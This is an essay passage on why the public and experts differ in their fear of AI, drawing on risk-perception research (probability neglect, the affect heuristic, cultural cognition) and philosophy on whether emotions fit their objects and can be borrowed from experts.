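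Driving is his best example. It killed more than 40,000 Americans a year, but few people feared it much. This is supposedly because driving is voluntary, though most people can't avoid travelling by car and nobody chooses to share the road with drunk drivers. Media attention is also on the list, and it too can be an effect of worry. In 1986 a truck carrying low-level nuclear waste got stuck under an overpass in New York. Nothing leaked and nobody was hurt, but the accident got intense local coverage because people were already afraid of nuclear waste.

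Margolis explains the difference by arguing that people often notice only one side of a choice. Precautions against a danger nearly always mean giving something up, and how a person reacts depends on whether they have in mind the harm from the danger, the loss from the precaution, or both.

| | Notices what precautions cost | Doesn't notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Notices the danger** | Weighs one against the other | "Better safe than sorry" |
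| **Doesn't notice** | "Waste not, want not" | Indifference |

On this view, a public that says "better safe than sorry" pushes for precautions that seem wasteful to experts, and each side finds the other's judgement perverse. Experts can also be more worried than the public. For years, they worried about smoking and driving without a seat belt while much of the public didn't.

If this theory is right, people's fear should subside when something draws their attention to what precautions would make them give up, even though the danger is the same. Margolis points to saccharin, which US regulators proposed to ban because it counted as a cause of cancer by their usual standards. People could easily see what they would lose, and they pressed Congress to block the ban.

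Americans have noticed some of AI's benefits. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 of them in late 2025, and 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards also mentioned a drawback, slower development, which 86% of people were willing to accept. But slower development is abstract. A question that mentioned a later cure for a relative's cancer would be closer to the saccharin case, and might well get a different answer.

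People may also see the benefits of AI but doubt that they will share in them. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to bring economic growth but not jobs.

Margolis was also writing about disputes over risks of about one in a million, where everyday experience is a poor guide. Many AI researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. If they are even roughly right, a frightened public isn't making the mistake he had in mind. His table may then describe some experts better than it describes the public, since people who spend their working lives on what AI could achieve are well placed to notice the benefits lost through caution.

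### Believing one's own side

The legal scholar Dan Kahan attributes such differences to people's values. According to his theory of *cultural cognition*, people credit the experts who seem to share their values and discount the others. So two groups can hear the same scientists and each conclude that the real experts agree with them.

Opinion about AI has recently begun to look a little like this. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

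If values alone decided whom people believed, Democrats and Republicans should have differed in 2023. A follower of Kahan would probably say that an issue divides people only once it becomes associated with one political side, and that this happened to AI when the Trump administration embraced the goal of winning the AI race. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026 offers some evidence for this: 37% of Democrats expected AI to make government less effective over the next ten years, compared with 22% of Republicans. However, some Democrats may have been thinking less about AI than about who was running the government.

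But YouGov's figures don't show which experts people believed, which is central to Kahan's theory. Liberals may have read more of the news, or the makeup of the group who call themselves liberal may have changed. The parties still largely agree on other questions. In another YouGov poll, from late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Cultural cognition might explain why one layperson is more worried than another, but it can't easily explain why the public as a whole differs from the experts.

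### Distrust of the companies

Most Americans don't trust the companies developing AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts.

Distrust of the companies can't explain much of the difference in worry between the public and experts in general, because the experts are nearly as distrustful. In Pew's survey, 55% of experts had little or no confidence in the companies, and among those at universities the figure was 60%, slightly higher than the public's. Only experts at private companies were much more trusting, at 39%.

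Margolis doubted that distrust explains much in disputes between experts and the public over risk. If people don't believe an official who tells them that nuclear waste is safe, by definition they don't trust him on that subject, but they may distrust him because they can't believe what he says. Margolis noted that people still trusted doctors and scientists in general, yet reassuring reports from panels of distinguished doctors and scientists had little effect on them.

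The September warnings also reversed the usual pattern, because insiders were alarming the public. Someone who disbelieved everything AI companies' employees said would have had to ignore Hubinger's 10% estimate as well. Distrust could still increase worry, because a person who thinks executives will cut corners has a reason to expect more accidents. That expectation is a belief about the risk itself, and it may be correct.

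### One evening at Harvard

Laypeople have also heard fewer of the arguments than experts, and a small study shows how much this can matter. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people, 89 answered both times.

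The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates how persuasive the event was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. People also became somewhat more confident in their answers.

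The audience was self-selected, and there was no control group, such as similar people who heard a different talk. Some may have raised their answers because they could tell what the speaker hoped for. Soares was also one of the study's two authors. Kestin and Soares collected the second set of answers straight after the event, when the talk was freshest in people's minds.

Even so, it's plausible that a good speaker can easily sway people who have heard few arguments. By contrast, the machine-learning specialists in Field's survey hardly changed their views after reading a short text. If newcomers are that easily swayed, a talk by LeCun might have moved them just as far in the other direction. Part of the gap between experts and the public may then depend on which speakers laypeople have heard.

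### Facts, values and different stakes

Much of the disagreement about AI and jobs would probably disappear if both sides accepted the same facts. Sacher and colleagues found that staff and US workers who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in both groups. The two groups seem to reason about the labour market in the same way but start from different beliefs about what AI will be able to do, and by 2030 it should be fairly clear whose beliefs were right.

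Brauner and colleagues found that, in their overall opinion of a scenario, the public gave perceived risk about half as much weight as perceived benefit, and the experts only a third as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone gives a scenario 2 points for benefit and 5 for risk. The public's total is 2 − 5/2, or −0.5, and the experts' is 2 − 5/3, or about +0.3. The public would then oppose the scenario and the experts would support it, even though they agree about its risk and benefit. Some of the difference in weighting could come from the way each group uses the scales, but much of it looks like a difference in values, which more facts might not remove.

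Many survey answers mix factual beliefs with values. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked who should read medical scans if AI had been proven more accurate than people. Even then, 81% preferred a combination of AI and a human, and 3% chose AI alone. People who doubted the proof were disagreeing about a fact. But someone could accept it and still want a person to be answerable for mistakes, and more accurate AI wouldn't change their mind.

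The same goes for fears about what AI will do to human life. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a May 2026 poll in which 69% of US adults said AI would weaken the bonds between people. Whether they are right is a hard factual question, but knowing how neural networks work doesn't help anyone decide how many weakened friendships a cure for Alzheimer's would be worth, because that is a question of value.

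In Pew's survey, 76% of experts and 24% of the public said AI was likely to benefit them personally. This was the survey's widest gap, but the two groups may hardly disagree, because each person was answering about their own life. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. Half of Pew's experts thought AI would drive better than people do. If they are right, the roads will be safer and the experts will probably benefit, but Theusch will still lose his job.

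## Does fear distort judgements of risk?

Theusch's job is probably more at risk than those of Pew's experts, so he can reasonably react differently to the same facts. But psychologists think some people worry because fear makes them bad at judging risks. If they are right, Vance had some reason to tell Americans not to be scared.

Fear could make someone think a catastrophe is more likely than the evidence suggests. Even if it doesn't change her estimate, it could stop that estimate from affecting what she wants done, so that she would demand the same precautions for a 0.1% chance of catastrophe as for a 10% chance.

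### One feeling, two judgements

The riskier people think a technology is, the less useful they tend to think it is. This is odd, because people don't put up with a dangerous technology for long unless it does some good, so the dangerous ones that survive should be useful. The usual explanation is the *affect heuristic* ("affect" means feeling), in which people judge how risky or useful a thing is by whether it feels good or bad. According to the review article *Affect Risk and Decision Making*, relying on an overall impression is easier than weighing pros and cons, especially when the question is complicated.

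In *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, Finucane and colleagues (2000) found that the link between seeing high risk and seeing low benefit was stronger when people had to answer quickly. They also found that information about a technology's risks changed what people thought of its benefits, and vice versa. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. Participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again.

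| What the text argued | Average change in the other judgement |
|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 |

The theory fits the first three results. It also predicts that people who learn a technology has few benefits will think it riskier, but they didn't.

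As Efendic and colleagues point out, neither experiment shows that feelings cause the pattern. Some participants may have taken "risky" to mean "bad". Moods caused by something unrelated to the risk provide a better test. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which people who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates of the risk of dying from floods, disease and other causes than people who had read happy ones. But in experiments with over 1,900 people, Alempaki and colleagues found that prompting people with a good or bad experience had no systematic effect on how much risk they would take.

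The affect heuristic may partly explain why the public rated Brauner and colleagues' AI scenarios as riskier and less useful than the experts did. If one feeling lies behind both ratings, neither the public nor the experts assessed AI's dangers and benefits separately.

The replication also casts doubt on Ball's suggestion that alarm helps sell AI by making it sound powerful, because reading about high risks made people think a technology less useful. Investors may reason differently, but a company that wanted ordinary customers to value its product would probably do better not to mention extinction.

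### When the odds stop mattering

Loewenstein and colleagues' *risk-as-feelings* hypothesis is that people react to a risk directly, with worry or dread, as well as estimating how likely and how bad the possible outcomes are. They argue that these feelings depend on things a careful estimate would mostly leave out, such as how vividly one can picture the outcome, and that when the feeling and the estimate disagree, the feeling often determines what people do. Most theories of choice assume instead that people decide based on their estimates, and treat any fear they feel as a by-product.

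A mental picture hardly changes with the odds. People imagine winning the lottery in much the same way whether the chance is one in ten thousand or one in ten million. In several experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues review, participants waited through a countdown for a painful electric shock. The stronger the shock they expected, the more their bodies reacted, as measured by heart rate and sweating. The probability of the shock made no difference, unless the experimenters said it was zero.

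Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether this insensitivity affects what people will pay. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome, which was either losing $20 or getting a short, painful but harmless shock. Participants then said how much they would pay to get out of it. These are the median answers:

| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
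|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The answers about money are roughly sensible, since a 99% chance of losing $20 costs $19.80 on average. The answers about the shock are hard to reconcile, because if avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about ten cents. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this *probability neglect*, which means reacting to how bad an outcome is while hardly responding to how likely it is.

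In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) tried to produce the effect with a realistic policy question. He asked 83 law students at Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was one in a million for some students and one in 100,000 for others. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports a second round with 67 students at Harvard.

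| Group and description | Mean payment (median), risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Mean payment (median), risk of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 ($25) | $194 ($100) |
| Chicago, gruesome | $133 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard, plain | $59 ($25) | $241 ($100) |
| Harvard, gruesome | $211 ($200) | $250 ($100) |

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) conclude in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that when the description was vivid, payments did not vary despite the tenfold difference in risk. The Harvard figures fit this, but they come from groups of only 13 to 20 students. At Chicago the medians were flat, but the mean still rose by 81% under the gruesome description, compared with 173% under the plain one. The difference between those increases could easily be chance.

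The answer sheet may also have hidden some sensitivity to the size of the risk. Students had to tick one of seven amounts, and the highest was "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $100 to eliminate the smaller risk could not report that she would pay $1,000 to eliminate the larger one.

Fear also can't be the whole explanation, because students who read the plain description neglected probability too. They offered only about three or four times as much money when the risk was ten times as high. Sunstein acknowledges that people are bad at telling small probabilities apart even when they are calm. In one study he cites, people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million.

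The shock experiment is better evidence about fear, since anyone can tell 1% from 99%, and the people who stood to lose $20 easily told them apart. Sunstein and Zeckhauser ran their own version, asking how much people would have to be paid to accept a shock. The amount was no different for a 1% chance of a shock than for a certain one. *A shocking experiment*, which had people choose between gambles involving painful shocks, found that they markedly distorted probabilities. Distorting a probability is a milder fault than ignoring it, and psychologists have found similar distortions in choices about money.

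Anger at whoever causes a risk seems to have a similar effect. In a study that Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe, people reacted to radiation from nuclear waste in the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. They reacted much less to an identical risk from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. Whether the radiation came from nuclear waste or radon mattered almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

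Zeckhauser and Sunstein allow that these people may have wanted compensation for the outrage itself, largely regardless of the odds. If so, the result isn't an error. Someone could be as angry with AI companies over a 1% chance of catastrophe as over a 10% chance because she thinks they had no right to impose either.

### Dangers that leave people unmoved

People also underreact to dangers that are hard to picture, as we would expect if feelings respond more to mental images than to odds. Flood insurance is hard to sell, even when heavily subsidized. People who have been through a flood, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy it, and Loewenstein and colleagues report that this holds even among people who think a future flood equally likely.

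Tiny risks that add up are also easy to dismiss. Sunstein cites a study that put the chance of dying in a car accident at 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% of participants said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that risk becomes a 1% chance of death.

Feelings are insensitive to the number of victims as well as to the odds. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuing by calculation from valuing by feeling. Someone who calculates counts each extra life, while someone who goes by feeling responds to the scene she imagines, and a larger number adds little to that response. Someone horrified by the thought of AI killing a million people probably can't feel 8,000 times as much horror at the thought of it killing eight billion. In this respect, fear is likely to make people underestimate how bad extinction would be.

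Wording matters for the same reason. "Kill us all" and "permanent disempowerment" both describe existential catastrophes, but the first brings deaths to mind and the second hardly anything, so a reader who goes by feeling will worry only about the first.

Fear can even make people avoid finding out whether they are in danger. In 1966, researchers showed visitors to a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer that varied in how frightening they were. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, those who saw the most frightening film cut down on smoking more than the others, but were less willing to have an X-ray that could show whether they were ill.

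Probability neglect can also make people undervalue precautions when a risk is large. Judging by the median answers about the shock, cutting its chance from 99% to 1% is worth only $3. Zeckhauser and Sunstein imagine someone facing such a likely harm saying "I'm sure it's going to happen anyway". Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone may see just as little point in a policy that would cut the chance from 90% to 50%, though few policies have ever done as much good. Amodei's complaint that doomerism is self-fulfilling makes sense as a criticism of this kind of neglect.

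### Fear and anger

*Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and avoided risks, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took risks, much as happy people did. Since anger is unpleasant too, unpleasantness alone doesn't explain why fear raises estimates of risk. Lerner and Keltner attribute the difference to how each emotion makes people see their situation. A frightened person feels that events are uncertain and out of her control, while an angry person feels surer of what is happening and of what she can do about it.

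*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports on a study of a representative sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear raised their estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, and anger did the reverse. This was true both of feelings they already had and of feelings the researchers induced.

A recent replication supports only part of the theory. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) studied 780 Americans and found the expected pattern in how optimistic people were about their future overall, but not for bad events in particular or in people's willingness to take risks. Chambers (2024), who handled the peer review, titled his recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*. The result for bad events matters most here because an AI catastrophe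 would be a bad event.

Lu and colleagues also measured how fearful or angry people generally are, and left out the original experiment that induced the emotions, so their results can't show that fear causes pessimism. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022) did induce emotions, putting each of 307 students into one of five emotional states or a neutral one, and the neutral students scored lowest on risk-taking. So we can't safely assume that a frightened person will be too cautious.

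It is also unclear how anger at AI companies affects people's estimates of risk. The nuclear waste study suggests that anger makes a danger seem greater, while the terrorism study suggests the opposite. But the nuclear waste study compared two different hazards, and people may have had other reasons to find nuclear waste more threatening than radon.

### Choosing without fear

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people need feelings of this kind to choose well. His evidence came largely from patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that he believed turns thoughts about the future into feelings about it. He and his colleagues had patients and healthy people play a card game for imaginary money, in which they could draw from any of four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but contained occasional huge losses, so anyone who kept drawing from them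 would lose overall. The other two paid $50 a card and were safer.

According to Loewenstein and colleagues, everyone tried all four decks and backed away from the risky ones after a big loss. But the patients went back to them sooner and often went bankrupt, although they understood the game and wanted to win. Healthy players who had some experience of the decks began to sweat slightly just before they drew a risky card, but the patients didn't. Damasio concluded that this brief alarm sums up what a person has learned about a choice, and that without it knowledge doesn't guide action.

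The patients lost, however, partly because of how the researchers had set up the decks. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the risky decks could easily be made more profitable, in which case the patients would beat healthy players, whose fear would keep them away from those decks. Similarly, employees who put their pensions into safe bonds miss the higher long-run returns on shares. The brain damage may also have impaired more than the patients' emotions. When other researchers gave the game to prisoners, psychopaths did no worse than the rest, although many psychologists had thought them deficient in fear.

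The game does support the claim that fear can be useful when experience has trained it. Healthy players learned to fear the risky decks by losing money on them. AI has never caused human extinction, so anyone's fear that it will must come from argument, imagination or smaller accidents. That doesn't make the fear wrong, but it can't reflect experience of the outcome itself, as the players' sweating did.

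The patients are more troubling as a model of someone who accepts that the danger is real but feels nothing. They could explain why the risky decks were bad but kept drawing from them. Researchers who have grown used to a 10% chance of catastrophe might have the same problem.

### From arsenic to AI

We can accuse someone of probability neglect only if we know roughly what the probability is. Sunstein had official figures for arsenic, and the risk was tiny. There are no official figures for AI catastrophe, and AI researchers' median estimate of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment is 50,000 times the smaller arsenic risk. If a person takes that estimate at face value, it can explain her alarm without any bias.

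People who reject the estimates altogether can't easily make the accusation either. Sunstein wants to insulate regulators from the public's neglect of probability, but he makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability. In those cases, he says, people "might do well to focus on the worst case". This is the *maximin* rule, under which people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no probability of extinction from AI is defensible, by Sunstein's standard it may be reasonable for people to think mostly about extinction.

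The exception doesn't justify every fear, though. Maximin requires people to look at the worst case of every option, but frightened people tend to look at only one worst case. If slowing AI down would let a reckless rival build the same system first, the worst case of slowing down is also extinction, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

Most people know something about the probability but not its exact value, and they can still be prone to probability neglect. Someone whose worry and preferred policies would be the same whether the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was the AI specialists' 3%, the superforecasters' 0.38% or one in a million isn't responding to probability. Worried readers can test themselves by asking which measures they would stop supporting if their estimate turned out to be a hundred times too high. Reassured readers can ask which measures they would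 start supporting if theirs turned out to be a hundred times too low.

### Whether experts are exempt

Sunstein thinks probability neglect explains many disputes between experts and the public, because experts are less prone to it. He adds that experts have biases too and are often wrong. His examples are hazards such as nuclear power and shark attacks, where experts can consult records or measurements. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such figures to check their feelings against, so temperament can affect their forecasts more.

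In their replication, Lu and colleagues did find the predicted pattern for ambiguous events, where people disagree about how predictable or controllable the outcome is. Their questions were about ordinary life events and their participants weren't experts. But few outcomes are more ambiguous than what superintelligence would do, so a fearful researcher and a cheerful one would probably give different estimates after reading the same papers.

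Probabilities may also affect experts' reasoning more than their fear. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which the chances of gain and loss affected how much people offered for investments, but hardly affected how worried they said they would be. An AI researcher could likewise reason carefully with a 10% estimate and be no more worried than he would be at 1%. His estimate would then be informative about the risk, even if his level of worry wasn't.

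A researcher who dreads AI, or loves working on it, may also let that feeling influence his risk estimate without noticing. If a frightened layperson then replaced her own estimate with his, his feelings would shape her view instead of her own. She can reduce this problem by consulting several experts who don't all feel the same way, but they may be hard to find in a field that people often enter because AI excites or frightens them.

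## Can an expert tell you what to feel?

A layperson who adopts an expert's estimate of the risk may wonder whether to adopt the expert's fear or calm as well. Copying the feelings of people who know more is sometimes sensible, as when a nervous passenger on a shaking plane looks to see how the cabin crew are reacting.

### Three ways to judge a fear

An emotion is *fitting* if it matches its object, as fear matches a real danger and grief matches a real loss. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson compare this to the truth of a belief. To fear a bull is to see it as dangerous, so the fear fits only if the bull is dangerous. The strength of the feeling matters too, since terror is too strong a response to a wasp. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, explains that a fearsome thing is one that merits fear, not necessarily one that causes it. For example, a gas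 leak that nobody can smell is fearsome even if everyone in the room is relaxed.

People also judge fear by whether it is useful or morally good, and they easily confuse these questions with whether it fits. *The good fit* (Yao, 2023) discusses two examples from D'Arms and Jacobson (2000). A widower may have a duty to his children not to grieve, but his wife's death is still sad. It may be wrong to laugh at a racist joke even if the joke is funny. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term *moralistic fallacy* for concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it.

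In arguments about AI, people more often confuse whether a feeling fits the situation with whether it is useful. Telling people in a burning theatre that panic will not help may be excellent advice, but it is not evidence that there is no fire. Likewise, the danger from AI may still merit fear even if being scared does no good.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that people should dwell on the danger because it is real. A surgeon whose patient is bleeding heavily has good reason to be alarmed, but it is more important that she keep her hands steady. D'Arms and Jacobson give the example of a brave warrior in a battle his side must not lose. The situation merits fear, but they think it best that he feels none.

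Yao agrees that the harm an emotion would do doesn't affect whether it fits. But she thinks we have to make moral judgements to work out what fits, because feeling accurately depends partly on caring about the right things. A man might believe that AI could kill millions of strangers and still feel nothing. His failing would be that he doesn't care enough about them. If Yao is right, technical knowledge alone won't make an expert's feelings a good guide.

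Fear of AI can also be fitting if no catastrophe ever happens. Someone who walks across a minefield unharmed was in danger the whole way. If humanity reaches 2036 safely, that alone won't show that people were wrong to be afraid in 2026, or refute a forecast that gave catastrophe a 10% chance.

### When feelings don't follow beliefs

In *Feeling Rational* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that a feeling is irrational if it rests on mistaken beliefs, or more precisely on bad ways of forming beliefs. If a hot iron is approaching your face and you are calm because you think it's cool, your calm is as misguided as fear of a cool iron would be. He therefore holds that calm needs justification like any other emotion. He adds that learning the truth can make feelings stronger, since people sometimes avoid a painful emotion by denying the facts behind it.

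His standard differs slightly from fit. If a trick of the light makes a cool iron look red-hot, fear of the iron rests on good evidence but doesn't fit, because there is no danger. Nobody yet knows how dangerous superintelligence would be, so for now people can only ask whether their fear or calm rests on a fair reading of the evidence.

*Contra this post from the Sequences*, a reply to Yudkowsky, accuses him of a "type error". A comment beneath Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar objection by comparing feelings to water from a tap. If someone turns on the hot tap thinking it's the cold one, his belief is wrong, but nobody would call the flow of hot water irrational. The comparison is weak because fear presents something as dangerous, whereas water doesn't present anything as true.

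Another comment raises a better objection. Yudkowsky writes that he would be happy to learn that his dead brother was alive. The commenter replies that he might not be happy if the brother were a serial killer who had escaped from prison and killed again. How a belief makes a person feel depends on what else they know and care about, so two people with the same belief can reasonably feel differently.

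In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how he came to take the arguments about AI catastrophe seriously but wasn't viscerally worried. He could picture nuclear war but not an AI catastrophe. He asked someone at the research institute where he later worked how to imagine AI killing people, and the person answered "whirling knives".

Carlsmith at first took his lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He trusted that reaction less after new chatbots startled him, even though they were about as good as he had predicted. He compares himself to recruits who would say, if asked, that the trenches will be horrible, but don't feel it until they arrive.

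This can distort a probability as well as a feeling. In one of his examples, someone is 80% sure that the next big AI model will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate should be 42% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1). But while the model is still far off and they feel no fear, they may guess only 20% for the first case, which gives 18% overall. When the model arrives and is scary smart, they jump to 50%, even though they expected this.

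Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In an earlier report, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. These figures imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant.

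It can be reasonable to expect to become more worried. Suppose you are going down a river that you think has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you. Your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile ahead saying so. Most likely you will pass that point without seeing a sign, and your estimate will rise to 10%. But there is a limit to how likely a large rise can be, because your present estimate should equal the average of your possible later ones, weighted by how likely you think each is. So you shouldn't think it more than 50% likely that your estimate will ever double.

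Carlsmith admits that future fear can mislead. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on board, but that is no reason to raise her estimate today. He says that whether to trust a future self is a judgement call, and he tends to trust his own about AI because that self will have seen more. This is a good reason to respect what his future self learns, but a weaker reason to respect his fear. Meeting a powerful machine gives him evidence of what it can do, but it also makes the danger more vivid, which raises fear without adding evidence. If his estimate jumps, he should ask what he has learned that justifies the change.

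### The case for copying an expert's fear

One appealing argument for deferring to experts about emotions as well as beliefs is that fear should match the danger, and experts know better than laypeople how great the danger is. Their fear is therefore more likely to match it, so on this argument laypeople should feel as experts do.

The argument assumes that experts' feelings follow their knowledge. Carlsmith's didn't, even after years of study. Researchers as a group may also be calm because they have grown used to the danger, or because people who found the work unbearable have left. An organisation that campaigns against AI risk probably selects for anxious people. If a layperson copied the mood of whichever group she met, her feelings would depend partly on the kind of person that group selects.

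Even if an expert's fear matched the danger perfectly, it might not be the right fear for someone else, because whether fear fits depends partly on what the person feeling it cares about and stands to lose. If driverless lorries are certain to arrive within five years, Theusch has more to fear than the engineer who designs them, and it would make no sense for him to share her cheerfulness. People's stakes differ less in an extinction, since everyone would die, but one person may mind most about her children and another about the end of human history.

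People also differ in what they can do about the danger. Alarm might help an engineer who could delay a dangerous release by prompting her to recheck the test results. A bus driver would only lose sleep over it. The danger warrants the same fear in both cases, but the fear is more useful to the engineer.

Yet it is reasonable for the passenger to watch the crew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 10% chance the plane is in trouble. She thinks the pilot would look relaxed 95% of the time in harmless turbulence, but only 10% of the time in a real emergency. If he looks relaxed, her estimate should fall to about 1%.

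His calm is informative because he has flown through turbulence many times and seen how it ended each time. Experience has trained his feelings, much as losses trained the healthy card players in Damasio's experiment to sweat before a risky draw. A calm announcement over the loudspeaker would reassure her less than his face, because pilots try to sound calm even in emergencies.

AI researchers have never lived through an extinction, so experience hasn't trained their feelings about one. Suppose a researcher would seem relaxed 60% of the time if the risk were small and 50% of the time if it were serious. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the risk was serious should then lower that estimate only to about 8.5% after meeting a relaxed researcher. A researcher's calm about a familiar problem, such as a failed training run, deserves much more trust.

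In either case, the passenger or layperson uses the expert's feeling as evidence about the danger. Her own fear can then respond to what she has learned, without her having to copy the expert's feeling. If she has a phobia, she may accept that the plane is safe and still be terrified, in which case she will need a different kind of help.

### Borrowed reactions

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about moral judgements. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral testimony*, imagines a tourist on his way to a boxing match who asks a friend where the stadium is. She says it's on 21st Street, and he believes her. She then tells him it's wrong to watch boxing, and he takes her word for that too and goes back to his hotel. Nearly everyone finds it odder that he trusts her about the morality of boxing than about the stadium's location.

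Sarah McGrath, whom Fletcher quotes, thinks this oddness is a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts. If such facts exist, some people presumably know more of them than others, and deferring to those people should be as ordinary as asking for directions.

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) argues that the case seems odd because the tourist may now know that watching boxing is wrong but doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding is a set of abilities, including explaining the reasons in one's own words and working out what follows in similar cases. If a shopkeeper gives the right change only because somebody told her to, she does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

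Fear adopted from an expert has the same drawback. A reader who is afraid of AI only because Hinton is can't tell whether a new safety test should reassure her, or whether a law against fake videos would reduce the danger he has in mind. She has to check what he thinks each time. If she knew that he fears losing control of systems more intelligent than people, she could work out some of this herself.

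Hills accepts that some people should still defer. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, so he ought to believe the women who point it out. The philosopher David Enoch defends moral deference more generally, arguing that someone who refuses to follow a better judge accepts a higher chance of wronging others. People who know their fears are unreliable could make a similar case for relying on someone steadier.

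People may not be able to adopt a feeling just because someone tells them to, though. Fletcher argues that moral feelings such as anger and guilt are at least difficult to form on someone's word alone, because they respond to features that their object seems to have. Carlsmith's experience fits this, since he had heard the arguments but had nothing to picture.

Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, thinks it is often reasonable to base your feelings on what others tell you. If a reliable friend says she saw someone do something wrong, you have some reason to disapprove. You would have less reason if she had said only that she saw someone do something, so the word "wrong" must have given you a reason. A more reliable witness, or a stronger word such as "monstrous", would give you a better reason. Wodak accepts that this doesn't work for every reaction,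 because it would be strange to laugh on hearing only that someone had told a good joke.

Fear seems closer to disapproval than to laughter. If a mountain guide says a path is dangerous, you can reasonably be afraid of it before you know whether the danger is ice or falling rocks. You learned a fact from the guide, but the concern for your life is yours. Similarly, someone who believes Hubinger's estimate and is frightened by it has taken only the estimate from Hubinger. They would be borrowing the fear only if they became afraid because Hubinger said people should be.

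*Moral Deference and the Proto-authority of Affect* argues that people are sometimes right to defer to someone else's feelings when deciding what to do. But it recommends following an "exemplar of virtue", and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone an exemplar. A layperson who wants an example of how to live with a frightening possibility might do better to look to a friend who has coped well with a serious illness.

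### What indignation notices

Most of this concerns how well fear matches the size of a danger. Roeser, in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), argues that emotions also reveal other things about a risk, such as whether people agreed to bear it and whether those who bear it share in the benefits. She starts from Slovic's finding that laypeople gave answers close to the experts' when asked how many deaths a technology caused each year, but very different answers when asked how risky it was. Laypeople were also considering things such as consent and fairness, which moral philosophers discuss too, so their disagreement with the experts wasn't simply a factual mistake.

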